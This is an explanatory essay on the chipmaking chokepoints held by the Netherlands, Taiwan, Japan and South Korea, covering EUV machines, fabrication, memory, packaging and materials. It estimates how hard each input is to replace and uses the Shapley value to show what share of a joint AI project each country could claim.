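# What share of a joint AI project could the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea claim for their hold over chipmaking?

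## What are the chip chokepoints, and what would a joint AI project divide?

The leading AI systems run on specialised processors called AI accelerators, and no country makes the best ones alone. The machines that print their finest patterns come from the Netherlands. Most of the factories that use those machines to make processors are in Taiwan, the memory beside each processor comes mainly from South Korea, and Japan supplies many of the materials and tools. A chokepoint is a step that one or very few suppliers control and that buyers cannot easily replace or work around. A chokepoint holder is a state with legal power over the companies at such a step.

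If several governments decided to build advanced AI together, the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea could contribute chipmaking capabilities as well as money, and could ask for a share of the gains in return. The size of that share depends on bargaining, and economists have a theory of how groups bargain. Applying it requires some knowledge of what each state would contribute, what there would be to divide, and what each would have if the talks failed.

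### From design to data center

Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, follows an accelerator from its specification to its use. The main steps and companies in his account are these:

| Step | Main companies | Home country |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States (Siemens EDA has a German owner) |
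| Accelerator design | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Amazon | United States |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Other factory tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA; Tokyo Electron | United States; Japan |
| Silicon wafers, photoresist | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO, JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo | Japan |
| Processor fabrication | TSMC; Samsung; Intel | Taiwan; South Korea; United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung; Micron | South Korea; United States |
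| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Server assembly | Hon Hai (Foxconn), Quanta, Wistron | Taiwan |
| Data centers | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | United States |

Nvidia, the largest seller of accelerators, hires other companies to make its chips. Its engineers use specialised software to lay out billions of transistors, then send the finished design to a chip factory, usually one of TSMC's.

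The factory builds the chip in layers on a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. For each layer, it coats the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light strikes it. A lithography machine then projects that layer's pattern from a mask, which works much like a stencil. Other machines etch material away or deposit more, and the cycle starts again. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 interview that a leading-edge wafer goes through about 70 rounds of lithography. Roughly 20 of them need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose very short wavelength allows the finest patterns.

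Only ASML makes EUV machines, but this Dutch chokepoint is also partly German and American, because the machines rely on technology from both countries. ASML's *Our business strategy* explains that laser pulses hit tiny droplets of tin in a near vacuum, 60,000 times a second, turning each into a plasma that emits EUV light. Almost every material absorbs that light, so the machine steers it with mirrors instead of ordinary lenses. The mirrors have more than 100 layers, and ASML developed them with the German company Zeiss. The light source comes from San Diego, according to Patel. According to heise online's *Lithography systems*, ASML's output depends on Zeiss and another German supplier, Trumpf.

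Japan's part is harder to see because it is spread over many products. Its companies supply the wafers, the photoresist and some of the machines that treat the wafer between exposures. According to the OECD, as cited by Marciniak, making a chip can take more than a thousand process steps, and some chips need as many as 500 specialised chemicals. Even a cheap chemical can hold up the whole production line if it must be very pure and customers take a long time to approve a new supplier.

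TSMC makes the processor silicon for Nvidia's B200, an accelerator from the generation before Nvidia's newest. Each B200 contains two pieces of this silicon, called dies, of about 800 square millimetres apiece. The research group Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's wafers for the chip cost about $17,000 each and that around 60 percent of the dies on them work.

A processor sits idle while it waits for data, so it needs memory close by. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed beside the processor. The B200 carries 192 gigabytes of HBM, which costs almost $2,900 per module at Epoch AI's central price of $15 a gigabyte. The newer Rubin generation uses eight stacks per processor and 72 processors per rack, or 576 stacks per rack, according to *Nvidia's Vera Rubin Ships at Storm Pace* (Park Ji-eun, 2026).

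The next step is packaging, which used to be a routine last step. TSMC's method, CoWoS, sets dies and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space, which is why Epoch AI calls CoWoS capacity a critical chokepoint. Packaging is also risky, because the dies and memory are lost if the finished package fails its test. Taiwan therefore holds two steps in a row, and its contract manufacturers do much of the server assembly that follows. NVIDIA (2026) counts 150 partners in Taiwan for its Rubin systems, in a network of more than 350 factories across 30 countries. Most of the racks go to American cloud companies.

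### What there would be to divide

A joint AI project is a project to develop advanced AI that several governments fund, supply and oversee together. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), a set of research notes that Forethought describes as work in progress, suggests that such a project could weaken the incentive to race, and with it some of the danger. It could also keep a very powerful technology out of the hands of a single government. The series takes seriously the possibility that the first project to build human-level general AI would grow into something like a world government. States also have an industrial reason to work together, because no country can cover every stage of the chip chain, as the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, a Spanish analysis of a US-led chip alliance of that name, points out.

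Suppose two parties, A and B, can each make half of a machine, and the finished machine is worth 100 more than the two halves cost to make, including a normal return on the money invested. That 100 is the surplus. Inputs that are worth more together than apart are complements. The two halves are extreme complements because each is worthless alone, so A and B each get 0 if they fail to agree. That 0 is each party's fallback. A and B are both veto players because there is no surplus unless both take part.

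Any split of the 100, even 95 for one party and 5 for the other, leaves both better off than 0, so we can't yet tell who gets what. An equal split seems natural only because nothing distinguishes A from B.

Now suppose an outside buyer offers A 30 above cost for its half. A's fallback rises to 30, so A will refuse anything lower, and the two bargain only over the other 70. If they share that 70 equally, A ends with 65 and B with 35. A gains because it has another buyer, even though its half is unchanged.

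If there is again no outside buyer, but a third party, C, has a half identical to A's, then A's and C's halves are substitutes, because B can build the machine with either. A therefore loses its veto, and B, now the only veto player, can play A and C off against each other. How much A and C keep depends on the rule of division. One such rule, the Shapley value, gives each member the average value it adds over all the orders in which members could join.

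The surplus from a joint AI project can be measured on the same scale of 100, though a state might receive its share in quite different forms.

Money is the simplest thing for the members to divide. A member could receive a share of the project's revenue, a fee, or a payment from another member, and the members' shares add up to the whole.

Access to the AI works differently because copying a trained model costs almost nothing. Japan can use the model without leaving less for South Korea, unless both need the same computers to run it. Access then depends on who has priority. The Elcano Royal Institute interprets Pax Silica as this kind of arrangement, in which outsiders can keep buying chips and AI services but allies get priority in a disruption.

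Votes are the hardest to measure, because a member's share of the votes is a poor guide to its power. If three members hold 49, 49 and 2 votes and decide by simple majority, any two of them can carry a decision, so the member with 2 votes has as much power as each of the others. If one member holds 51 votes instead, it can decide alone, and the remaining 49 votes give the others no power, however they divide them.

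To be included in shares that add up to 100, access and votes have to be valued at what a state would pay for them, which is a strong assumption. A government that fears exclusion from the technology might value a vote far above any money on offer, while another might want only the income. Forethought treats influence over decisions separately from the sharing of benefits, and a country could well get one without the other.

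### The state and the company

The Netherlands and ASML own different things. ASML is a listed company whose shares trade in Amsterdam and on Nasdaq in New York. According to ASML's *Corporate governance*, the company's management and supervisory boards answer to the general meeting of shareholders. ASML's *Strategic report* gives 2025 sales of €32.7 billion and says the company returned €8.5 billion to shareholders that year. If ASML charged a joint AI project twice as much for its machines, the extra profit would go first to those shareholders, wherever they live, and the Dutch treasury would collect some tax.

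The Dutch government's own hold over chipmaking is its power to grant or refuse export licences. Governments have already used such powers at some cost to their own companies. The Elcano Royal Institute reports that the Netherlands accepted American conditions requiring ASML to stop selling advanced lithography equipment to China, and that South Korean memory makers limited their sales and factory upgrades there after pressure from Washington.

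The Dutch government can use export licensing to keep a machine in the Netherlands, but not to make ASML build more machines or put the project ahead of other customers. ASML makes those decisions. Marciniak lists capacity allocation among the powers of companies and export restrictions among those of governments. A Dutch minister who promised a steady supply of EUV machines would need a contract with ASML, or some other law, to keep the promise.

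The distinction also changes what counts as a substitute. A buyer that falls out with SK Hynix can go to Samsung, but if it falls out with the South Korean government, it may lose both and be left with only Micron. Competing companies can thus form a single chokepoint when the same state controls their exports.

Several states can also hold power over one company. The United States' foreign direct product rule applies its export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. Every EUV machine contains a light source from San Diego, so the United States also has power over what ASML ships. The Dutch government can refuse an export licence on its own, but it may need American approval to promise delivery.

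The United States has come close to using export licences to raise money for the state. In August 2025 it allowed Nvidia to sell some of its H20 chips, a restricted model, to certain customers in China, and officials said they expected 15 percent or more of the revenue. Nvidia states in its *2026 Annual Report* that sales under these licences came to about $60 million and that the government published no regulation codifying the charge. Fifteen percent of those sales would be $9 million. That sum is trivial, but a chokepoint holder would need the same kind of charge, paid to the government for permission on top of the company's price.

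### Why cost does not settle the claim

If each country's share matched the cost of its input, the Netherlands would get an oddly small share for its EUV machines, judging by Patel's figures. He estimates that the chips for one gigawatt of data center capacity need about 2 million wafer passes through EUV machines. A machine that handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time completes about 590,000 passes a year, so making the chips in a year takes about three and a half machines. Those machines cost about $1.2 billion, or 2.4 percent of the data center's cost of about $50 billion.

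Even that is probably too high. The machines last for many years, and if their purchase cost is spread over ten, the cost for one gigawatt falls to about $120 million, or a quarter of one percent. ASML also rates its current model at 230 wafers an hour, three times Patel's figure. Machines in real factories run slower than their rating, and many are older models, so actual output is presumably between the two figures. On any of these assumptions, lithography is a very small part of the total cost, but leading-edge chips can't be made without it.

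Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gives the general rule that if an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1 percent rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ percent. For EUV machines θ is 0.024, so doubling their price would raise the cost of the data center by 2.4 percent. Akimitsu concludes that the threat from such an input is losing it, and hardly at all its price. That is right for a buyer worried about costs, but the small share also means the seller could charge far more before customers gave up on the data center. Patel thinks ASML could charge much more than it does, and says it has never raised prices by more than its machines improved.

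Costs also mislead in the other direction, by overstating some suppliers' contributions. Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63 percent of spending on AI chip components at the end of 2025, against 13 percent for the processor dies and 15 percent for packaging. Dividing by cost would give the memory makers more than twice as much as TSMC earns for both of its steps, although an accelerator needs both a processor and memory to work. These costs are the prices chip designers pay, so they already include the memory makers' profits. Memory's share was 52 percent in early 2024. If part of the rise since then comes from higher prices in a shortage, as seems likely, the cost share partly reflects how hard the suppliers have bargained and can hardly serve as a neutral standard for what they deserve.

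But the power to stop production can't determine each state's share either, because so many suppliers have it. The Elcano Royal Institute counts more than 50 points in the chip chain where a single region holds over 65 percent of the world market. ASML buys from 5,100 suppliers, and one of them, Zeiss, has the same power over ASML that ASML has over its own customers. If the ability to halt a project worth 100 entitled a state to the whole surplus, the four chip countries could each claim 100, as could Germany for the mirrors and the United States for the designs, and the claims would total 600.

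## How hard would each country's input be to replace?

Each of those six countries could halt a joint AI project, but some could halt it for much longer than others. A project that lost one maker of a common process gas might find another within months, while one that lost ASML would have no replacement for years. This matters in bargaining because a buyer's fallback includes whatever it could build or buy instead.

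A country's bargaining power also depends on how soon losing its input would hurt. An input that takes ten years to replace gives its holder little power in this month's talks if nobody would miss it until next year. A shortage of a replaceable input can still do great damage in a few weeks.

### What a concentration index measures

Akimitsu scores most layers of the AI supply chain on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and four equal suppliers score 4 × 25², or 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce it. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

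On Akimitsu's figures for July 2026, HBM has a market concentration score of 4,174, equivalent to a market split equally among 2.4 companies. Advanced packaging scores 8,100, equivalent to 1.2 companies, and EUV lithography scores about 10,000, equivalent to about one. Cloud computing scores only 1,410.

This is a working paper by a single author, and several of its shares come from market trackers, which are research firms that estimate sales. The EUV figure is safe, since ASML's annual report also describes the company as the world's only maker of EUV systems. The HBM score is calculated from shares of 57 percent for SK Hynix, 22 for Samsung and 21 for Micron. Those shares come from one tracker, Counterpoint Research, and Akimitsu warns that such shares move from quarter to quarter. The packaging score is 90 squared, based on TSMC's estimated 90 percent share. It is probably the least reliable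 of the three, because CoWoS is TSMC's own method and the share depends on which rival methods count as equivalent. The paper's introduction also contradicts the HBM score by listing memory among the markets that score above 8,000.

Even with perfect data, the index would not measure how hard a supplier is to replace. China produces 99 percent of the world's gallium, a metal that some chips need, so gallium scores 9,804. But gallium is present in trace amounts in aluminium ore, and Western refineries already process about a third of the world's alumina, which is made from that ore, while recovering almost none of the gallium. Akimitsu cites an assessment that existing ore streams could yield five times current production. Refiners would have to add recovery equipment to existing plants, which is a much smaller job than building a memory industry, so gallium is easier to replace than HBM even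 though its score is more than twice as high.

The score also depends on whether suppliers are counted by company or by country. South Korea controls the exports of both SK Hynix and Samsung, which together have 79 percent of HBM. Counting them as one supplier raises the score from 4,174 to 6,682. Four Japanese companies with a quarter of a market each would score 2,500 if counted separately and 10,000 if counted as one country.

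The score also depends on how the market is defined. *Stress-Testing EU-Taiwan Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Maremonti, 2026) puts TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking in 2024 at just over 55 percent, which would contribute about 3,000 points. Taiwan's share of the most advanced chips is above 90 percent, which would contribute more than 8,100. Akimitsu answers that each market in the paper is a single production step with few ready substitutes, so a high score reflects a real bottleneck. This is true of EUV machines, but the paper's own evidence on recovery counts against it for gallium, at least over a period of years.

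### The Netherlands: EUV machines

*Challenges to Chokepoints* proposes three tests that go beyond market share: a chokepoint should have few substitutes, high barriers to new entrants, and no easy way to innovate around it. It finds that ASML passes all three. The paper is by Dylan, who used to lead policy work at the UK AI Security Institute and is not the Dylan Patel quoted earlier.

The original development of EUV is the best evidence of how long a replacement would take. In 1996 the US Congress cut funding for EUV research, and Intel formed a consortium to continue it. ASML's European consortium merged with Intel's in 1999. Two years later ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, the leading American lithography company, and became the only lithography company with access to the American patents. It shipped its first EUV machine for high-volume manufacturing in 2018, 22 years after Congress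 cut the funding. Dylan cites estimates that the research and development cost tens of billions of dollars. ASML spent €23 billion on research from 2019 to 2025, though that covers all its products.

A second developer would have an easier time because it would know that the machine can work and could hire people who have built one, but finishing in ten years would still be fast.

Much of ASML's EUV machine isn't Dutch. ASML says it buys about 80 percent of its materials and parts, and for EUV it often has only one supplier. Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, builds the light source around a high-power laser from Trumpf. Zeiss supplies the mirrors and all the other optics. ASML says that Zeiss's capacity limits how many machines it can produce, and that it would effectively have to cease business if Zeiss stopped supplying it for long. According to Maremonti, the machine has up to 700,000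 components and costs up to $250 million.

If the Dutch government left the project while Germany and the United States stayed, the project could still obtain mirrors, lasers and light sources, but it would have no company that had ever assembled them into an EUV machine. If Germany left instead, ASML could finish only the machines for which it already had optics. Replacing Zeiss would probably take about as long as replacing ASML, so the Netherlands shares the hold over EUV with Germany and the United States.

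The alternatives to EUV fall well short so far. The Japanese company Canon sells a nanoimprint machine that stamps the pattern onto the wafer without EUV light, but a stamp with such tiny features wears out. Dylan reports that Canon has not solved this despite persistent investment, and that analysts don't expect nanoimprint to replace EUV at the leading edge soon.

Two American start-ups are trying to make the light with particle accelerators instead. xLight wants to feed its EUV light into ASML's machines, so its success would threaten Cymer's place in the supply chain more than ASML's. Substrate aims to replace the whole machine with one that prints with X-rays. Both were still developing their technology when they set out these plans in 2025.

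The nearest working substitute for EUV is the older deep ultraviolet machine, which ASML and Japan's Nikon both make. It can print finer patterns than it was built for by exposing the same layer several times, and China's chipmakers have tried to manage without EUV this way. This method takes more masks and steps, and fewer of the finished chips work. A project could use it to get some chips, at a higher cost and with poorer performance, while it waited for something better.

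If the Netherlands refused to ship new machines, the old ones would keep running. About 95 percent of the systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. If chipmakers had 100 EUV machines and ASML stopped delivering the 25 it would have added in the next year, they would still have 100 at the end of the year, 20 percent fewer than the planned 125.

Stopping service would hurt more. ASML's engineers work in customers' factories, and Dylan notes that some repairs, such as replacing the wiring around the nozzle of the light source, depend on experience and can't be automated. If 3 percent of the working machines failed each month and nobody could repair them, about 69 of the 100 would be left after a year, 45 percent below the plan of 125. The 3 percent is an assumption, and the real figure might be much lower at first, while customers still had spare parts. ASML also has factories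 in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States and repairs more and more parts close to its customers, so a Dutch government order might not end all service at once.

Service and upgrades brought in €3.3 billion of ASML's €11.7 billion in sales in the third quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). Some of these upgrades increase output. ASML's current standard EUV model processes 37 percent more wafers an hour than its predecessor, and customers can upgrade older machines in the field. In a cutoff, chipmakers would therefore also lose gains they expected from machines they already own.

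A halt in deliveries would affect AI companies only slowly, because a new machine takes months to install and test, and a wafer can then spend up to six months in the factory before it becomes finished chips. The supply of accelerators might keep to plan for about a year before falling behind. The loss would eventually be substantial. ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at about 65 standard EUV machines. At Patel's rate of three and a half machines for each gigawatt of data center a year, that is enough to add chipmaking capacity for almost 19 gigawatts a year if every machine went to AI processors, though many go to memory and phone chips instead.

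ASML plans to raise that capacity by 30 percent in 2027, to about 85 machines, and was considering a further 30 percent increase in 2028, to about 110. In October it said that even this would not fully meet demand in either year, and some customers have asked about orders for 2029 and 2030. A new project that wanted its own machines soon would need another customer's place in the queue. Priority is therefore valuable even without any threat to cut off supply, but ASML decides who gets it, not the Dutch government.

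### Taiwan: fabrication and packaging

Taiwan makes more than 90 percent of leading-edge chips and virtually all the processors used to train AI. Maremonti takes this from the US International Trade Administration, and the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) gives about 90 percent. Akimitsu's 92 percent comes from a 2021 report, published before TSMC's first Arizona factory opened. Sources often repeat such figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, but none puts the share much lower.

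TSMC itself is building the best substitute for Taiwan. It announced its Arizona site in 2020 and has expanded the plan several times. By May 2026 one of six planned factories was running, and a large proportion of its chips reportedly worked. In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC presented the first wafer made there for the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. So the United States can already make some of these dies at home, though far fewer than Taiwan.

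The Trump administration wants American factories to meet 40 percent of the country's demand for advanced chips by the time the president's term ends in January 2029. Taiwan's government has called a shift on that scale impossible. The Stimson Center thinks Taiwan's industry is hard to copy because it has more than 300 companies close to one another, covering every stage from design to testing, and a steady supply of trained workers. TSMC also began producing its newest generation of chips, called 2 nanometres, in Taiwan at the end of 2025, so a factory abroad has to catch up with technology that is still advancing.

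In 2025, TSMC expected to spend $165 billion in Arizona and to end up with about 30 percent of its most advanced capacity there. At that rate, replacing all of TSMC's most advanced capacity would cost about $550 billion. This estimate is crude, because the $165 billion also covers packaging plants and a research center, and because the first factories in a new place cost more than later ones. Taiwanese companies are paying for much of the new capacity themselves. Under a trade agreement of January 2026, they promised to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, which will weaken Taiwan's hold if they keep the promise.

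TSMC owns the Arizona factories, so they would protect buyers better against a blockade or a war than against a dispute with TSMC. The United States has legal power over the buildings and machines, but the factories would probably struggle without engineers and support from TSMC's headquarters.

Three companies besides TSMC could in principle make advanced processors. Intel began producing chips with its most advanced process, 18A, in Arizona in 2025, but it has mostly made chips of its own design and has few large outside customers. Samsung has more experience making chips for other companies and signed a $16.5 billion agreement in 2025 to make them for Tesla at a new factory in Texas. Rapidus, a Japanese company funded largely by its government, made its first 2-nanometre test transistors in 2025 and aims for volume production in 2027. None of them can quickly take over TSMC's orders, because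 a chip's layout depends on the process of the factory that makes it. Moving to another manufacturer means redoing much of the design and testing, which usually takes a year or more.

A project that left TSMC for Samsung would depend more on South Korea, which already supplies the memory chips, and one that moved to Rapidus would depend more on Japan. Of the three alternatives, only Intel is based outside the four chip countries, and it still needs Dutch machines and Japanese materials.

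Packaging looks easier to move than fabrication because it uses coarser patterns and cheaper factories. Intel has its own method for joining dies and memory, and Amkor, an American packaging company, is building a $7 billion complex in Arizona, where it expects to start production in 2028. For now, other Taiwanese companies are among the closest alternatives to TSMC. Maremonti names ASE and SPIL, which would help a buyer in a dispute with TSMC, but not if Taiwan banned exports.

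A Taiwanese cutoff would hurt almost at once, because new accelerators would stop arriving after the shipments already on their way had landed. Packaging is the last difficult step before an accelerator goes into a server, and dies made in Arizona have also had to go to Taiwan for it. A project could keep training and running models on the processors it had, but it couldn't add more.

Such a cutoff could happen without Taiwan choosing it. The island imports about 97 percent of its energy, and Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz in March 2026 disrupted supplies of gas and helium. Chip factories need helium, and Qatar produces about a third of the world's supply. Buyers therefore want a second source however good their relations with Taiwan are, and that demand will gradually weaken Taiwan's position over the next ten years.

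### South Korea: high-bandwidth memory

If South Korea stopped exporting HBM and every accelerator still needed the same amount, the world could build only 21 accelerators for every 100 it builds now, based on the shares behind Akimitsu's index. Micron would have to raise its output almost fivefold to make up the difference.

Micron, the nearest allied substitute, could thus replace only a small part of South Korea's memory supply, while EUV has no real substitute at all. Micron has its headquarters in Idaho but makes most of its memory chips in Taiwan and Japan. Its new factory in Idaho should produce its first wafers in 2027. Until such factories reach full output, a project that lost South Korea would rely on memory that Micron makes mostly in Taiwan and Japan, two of the other chokepoint countries.

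Money alone can't speed this up much. A memory factory takes two or three years to build and equip, and costs well over $10 billion. HBM is also harder to make than ordinary memory, because the manufacturer has to thin the chips, stack them and connect them with vertical wiring, and one bad layer can ruin a stack. Even Samsung, one of the largest memory makers, needed more than a year to get Nvidia's approval for one generation of HBM, so a newcomer would presumably need longer.

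The memory shortage of 2026 has strengthened South Korea's hold. Memory makers lost heavily when demand collapsed in 2023 and added little capacity afterwards. Then AI companies began buying huge quantities. ASML reports that by the end of 2025 memory prices had reached their highest level in at least a decade. In July 2026 it said that AI was still driving demand for memory chips and that its customers were speeding up their expansion plans. With supply this short, Micron probably can't offer much to a customer that SK Hynix turns away.

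But the shortage also shows that extra HBM could come from ordinary DRAM production. HBM stacks are made of a form of DRAM, the working memory in every phone and computer, and manufacturers can shift production from one to the other within limits. Governments that cared enough could outbid phone makers or order the shift. This would help a project that faced only high demand, but it would do much less against a South Korean export ban, because South Korean companies make most of the ordinary DRAM too.

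Memory shortages usually end when new factories open, often several at the same time, and prices collapse, as they did in 2023. South Korea would then have less bargaining power even with the same market share, because Micron would have spare capacity. A share of the project that South Korea negotiated in 2026 might be larger than it could negotiate in 2029.

Designers can also reduce how much HBM they need. Some AI processors use ordinary graphics memory, and others keep more data on the processor itself. These chips work well for certain tasks, especially running a finished model, but none has replaced chips with HBM for training the largest models.

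A memory cutoff would hurt within weeks, because TSMC needs the memory at the packaging stage and nobody has large stocks during a shortage. The harm would be partly reversible, since finished processor dies keep well and TSMC could package them later if the two sides settled.

### Japan: photoresist, wafers and coating tools

Japan's hold over chipmaking comes from several companies in several markets, all under one government. No Japanese company has a position like ASML's across the whole supply chain.

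Japan's strongest position is in the machines that coat wafers with photoresist before exposure and develop the pattern afterwards. Tokyo Electron says it makes about 90 percent of them and nearly all of those that work alongside EUV machines. An allied government could build on the few competitors in Japan and South Korea, but their machines would have to be shown to work on the finest patterns. Five years seems a reasonable guess for replacing Tokyo Electron's machines. As with EUV, the machines already in factories would keep running, so a halt in sales would take about a year to show in chip output.

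Four Japanese companies (JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm) supply about nine-tenths of the world's advanced photoresist, by common industry estimates. Outside Japan, Germany's Merck KGaA and South Korea's Dongjin Semichem make related materials, and the American toolmaker Lam Research has developed a resist that a machine deposits as a dry film. None of these alternatives requires a scientific breakthrough or a huge factory, but switching to one is slow. A slightly different resist changes how the pattern forms, so a chipmaker has to retune its process and check the yield before it trusts the new material. This can take a year or more for each product, though a chipmaker in serious trouble would accept worse yields to finish sooner.

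A photoresist shortage would hurt chipmakers sooner than the material's price or replaceability would suggest. Photoresist goes bad within months, so factories can't stockpile several years' supply. Every wafer needs a fresh coat for each of its roughly 70 rounds of lithography, so a factory that ran out could not finish the wafers already on the line.

A factory that ran out of plain silicon wafers could not start new chips but could still finish those in progress, which might take up to six months. Blank wafers are also easy to store. Akimitsu reports that five companies supply 90 percent of them. If the five had equal shares, the market would score only 1,620, below the American threshold for high concentration, but two of them, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, are Japanese and together have roughly half the market. The other three, in Taiwan, Germany and South Korea, would have to about double their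 output to replace Japan. The Taiwanese company, GlobalWafers, announced a $3.5 billion wafer plant in Texas in 2022 and opened it in 2025, which suggests that a determined effort would take about three years.

In July 2019 Japan began to require individual licences to export three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, including photoresist for EUV. South Korean chipmakers kept producing, partly because Japan granted licences and partly because they found other sources, including a Japanese company's joint venture in Belgium that supplied resist. Japanese companies compete with each other and have factories abroad, which makes it harder for the Japanese government to stop every shipment.

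Still, replacing all these products together would be much harder than replacing any one of them. If Japan withheld photoresist, wafers and coating tools at the same time, a chipmaker would have to change several parts of a delicate process at once, and when the yield fell it would not know which change had caused it.

### Replaceability and speed of harm compared

The ranking of the four countries depends a good deal on whether it measures how hard their inputs are to replace or how soon losing them would have an effect. Losing inputs near the end of the chain, such as packaging and memory, would have an effect within weeks. The machines at the beginning are the hardest to replace, but losing them would take the longest to have an effect.

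The estimates in the table are rough judgements based on the evidence above. They assume that the named country cuts off supply completely, the other allies spend generously, and everyone else keeps cooperating. "Harm" means that fewer new accelerators are made than planned.

| Difficulty (1 = hardest) | Input | Nearest allied substitute | Time and money to replace most of it | Speed (1 = fastest) | When harm would begin |
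|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | EUV machines (Netherlands, with Germany and the United States) | Older lithography with repeated exposures | 10 years or more; tens of billions of dollars | 7 | About a year; within months if service stops too |
| 2 | Leading-edge fabrication (Taiwan) | TSMC Arizona, Samsung, Intel; later Rapidus | 5 to 10 years; hundreds of billions | 3 | 1 to 3 months if only the chip factories stop |
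| 3 | Coating tools (Japan) | Small competitors in South Korea | About 5 years; billions | 6 | About a year |
| 4 | High-bandwidth memory (South Korea) | Micron | 3 to 5 years; tens of billions | 2 | Weeks |
| 5 | Advanced packaging (Taiwan) | Intel, Amkor | 2 to 4 years; billions to tens of billions | 1 | Days to weeks |
| 6 | Silicon wafers (Japan) | Producers in Taiwan, Germany and South Korea | About 3 years; billions | 5 | 6 months or more |
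| 7 | Photoresist (Japan) | Merck KGaA, Dongjin Semichem, Lam Research | 1 to 3 years; probably a few billion at most | 4 | A few months |

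## What share does the Shapley value give an indispensable member?

If the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were all indispensable to a joint AI project, the Shapley value would give each of them 20 out of a surplus of 100. The Netherlands would get this share even though its machines make up only 2.4 percent of a data center's cost. Few inputs stay indispensable forever, however. A supplier's share shrinks if the United States has a fallback, if the project can manage partly without the supplier's input, or if somebody can replace that input within a few years.

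### Averaging over the joining orders

The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953. It gives each member the amount that member adds to the group's earnings by joining, averaged over every possible order of joining.

Take again the machine worth 100, where B makes one half and A and C make identical versions of the other. Three members can arrive in six orders:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
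|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Average | 16.7 | 66.7 | 16.7 |

B completes the machine in four of the six orders. A completes it only in the order B, A, C, and C only in the order B, C, A. Narahari (2012), in *The Shapley Value*, works through the same problem with 300 to divide and gets 200 for the indispensable member and 50 for each of the other two.

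Five members can arrive in 120 orders and ten members in more than 3.6 million, so it is quicker to count groups than orders. Write v(S) for what a group S can earn by itself, s for the number of members in S, and n for the number of members in the whole project. The Shapley value of member i is then

φᵢ = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every group S that does not include i. The second bracket is what i adds to the group. The first is the probability that the members of S, and nobody else, have arrived before i. For B in the example, there is a 1/3 chance that nobody has arrived yet, a 1/6 chance that only A has, a 1/6 chance that only C has, and a 1/3 chance that both have. B adds nothing in the first case and 100 in the other three, which gives 100 × (1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3) = 66.7.

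Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies three axioms, which Narahari calls symmetry, linearity and carrier. Symmetry means that a member's share depends on its role, not its name, so two members who add the same amount to every group get the same share. The carrier axiom means that members who never add anything get nothing, and the others divide the whole amount. Under linearity, if a coin toss will decide whether a project is worth 100 or 40, each member's share before the toss is the average of its shares in the two cases. One can therefore split a project into parts, divide each part separately and add up the results, which makes most of the calculations below short.

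Symmetry is the axiom a diplomat would object to, because it means a government can't raise its share by pointing to its larger population or higher spending, unless these change what some group of members could earn.

### Five indispensable members

Suppose the project earns nothing unless all five countries take part. The last country to arrive then adds the whole 100, and the others add nothing. Each country is last in 24 of the 120 possible orders of arrival, so each gets 20. In general, n indispensable members get 100/n each, which Narahari proves as a step in showing that Shapley's rule is the only one that fits the axioms.

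These shares come on top of the ordinary payments for the inputs, so ASML would still receive its normal price and the Dutch 20 would be extra.

The shares depend heavily on how many countries are indispensable. If Germany joined as a sixth veto player because of Zeiss's mirrors, each share would fall to 16.7. The Netherlands would lose 3.3 even though its own position had not changed. Another indispensable member, such as an investor whose money nobody else could provide, would reduce the shares again.

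### A fallback for the United States

With its chip designers, data centers and first advanced factories, the United States might manage a smaller project by itself. Say that it could earn 60 alone, and that this rises to 100 only if all four chokepoint holders join. (The 60 is an assumption, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.)

Linearity allows us to divide the project into two parts. The United States can produce the first 60 without help, so it keeps all of it. The other 40 needs all five countries, so each gets a fifth of it:

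(100 − 60) / 5 = 8

Each chokepoint holder gets 8 and the United States gets 60 + 8 = 68. The fallback cuts each holder's share from 20 to 8 and raises the American share by 48. The United States would therefore gain by spending anything less than 48 to create such a fallback, even if it never used it.

Hubert and Ikonnikova found something similar for real chokepoint states in *Investment Options and Bargaining Power* (2009). They used the Shapley value to calculate how Russia and its neighbours would divide the profit from Russian gas sold to Western Europe. Russia had the gas, but most of it had to cross Ukraine or Belarus. With the existing pipelines and no way to build more, Russia's share was 57.1 percent, Ukraine's 31.8 percent and Belarus's 11.1 percent. When they allowed Russia to build Nord Stream, an expensive pipeline under the Baltic Sea that avoids every transit country, Russia's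 share rose to 79.7 percent and Ukraine's fell to 15.1 percent. The shares shifted even though, in the model, the countries acting together would never have built Nord Stream, because the existing pipelines had enough capacity.

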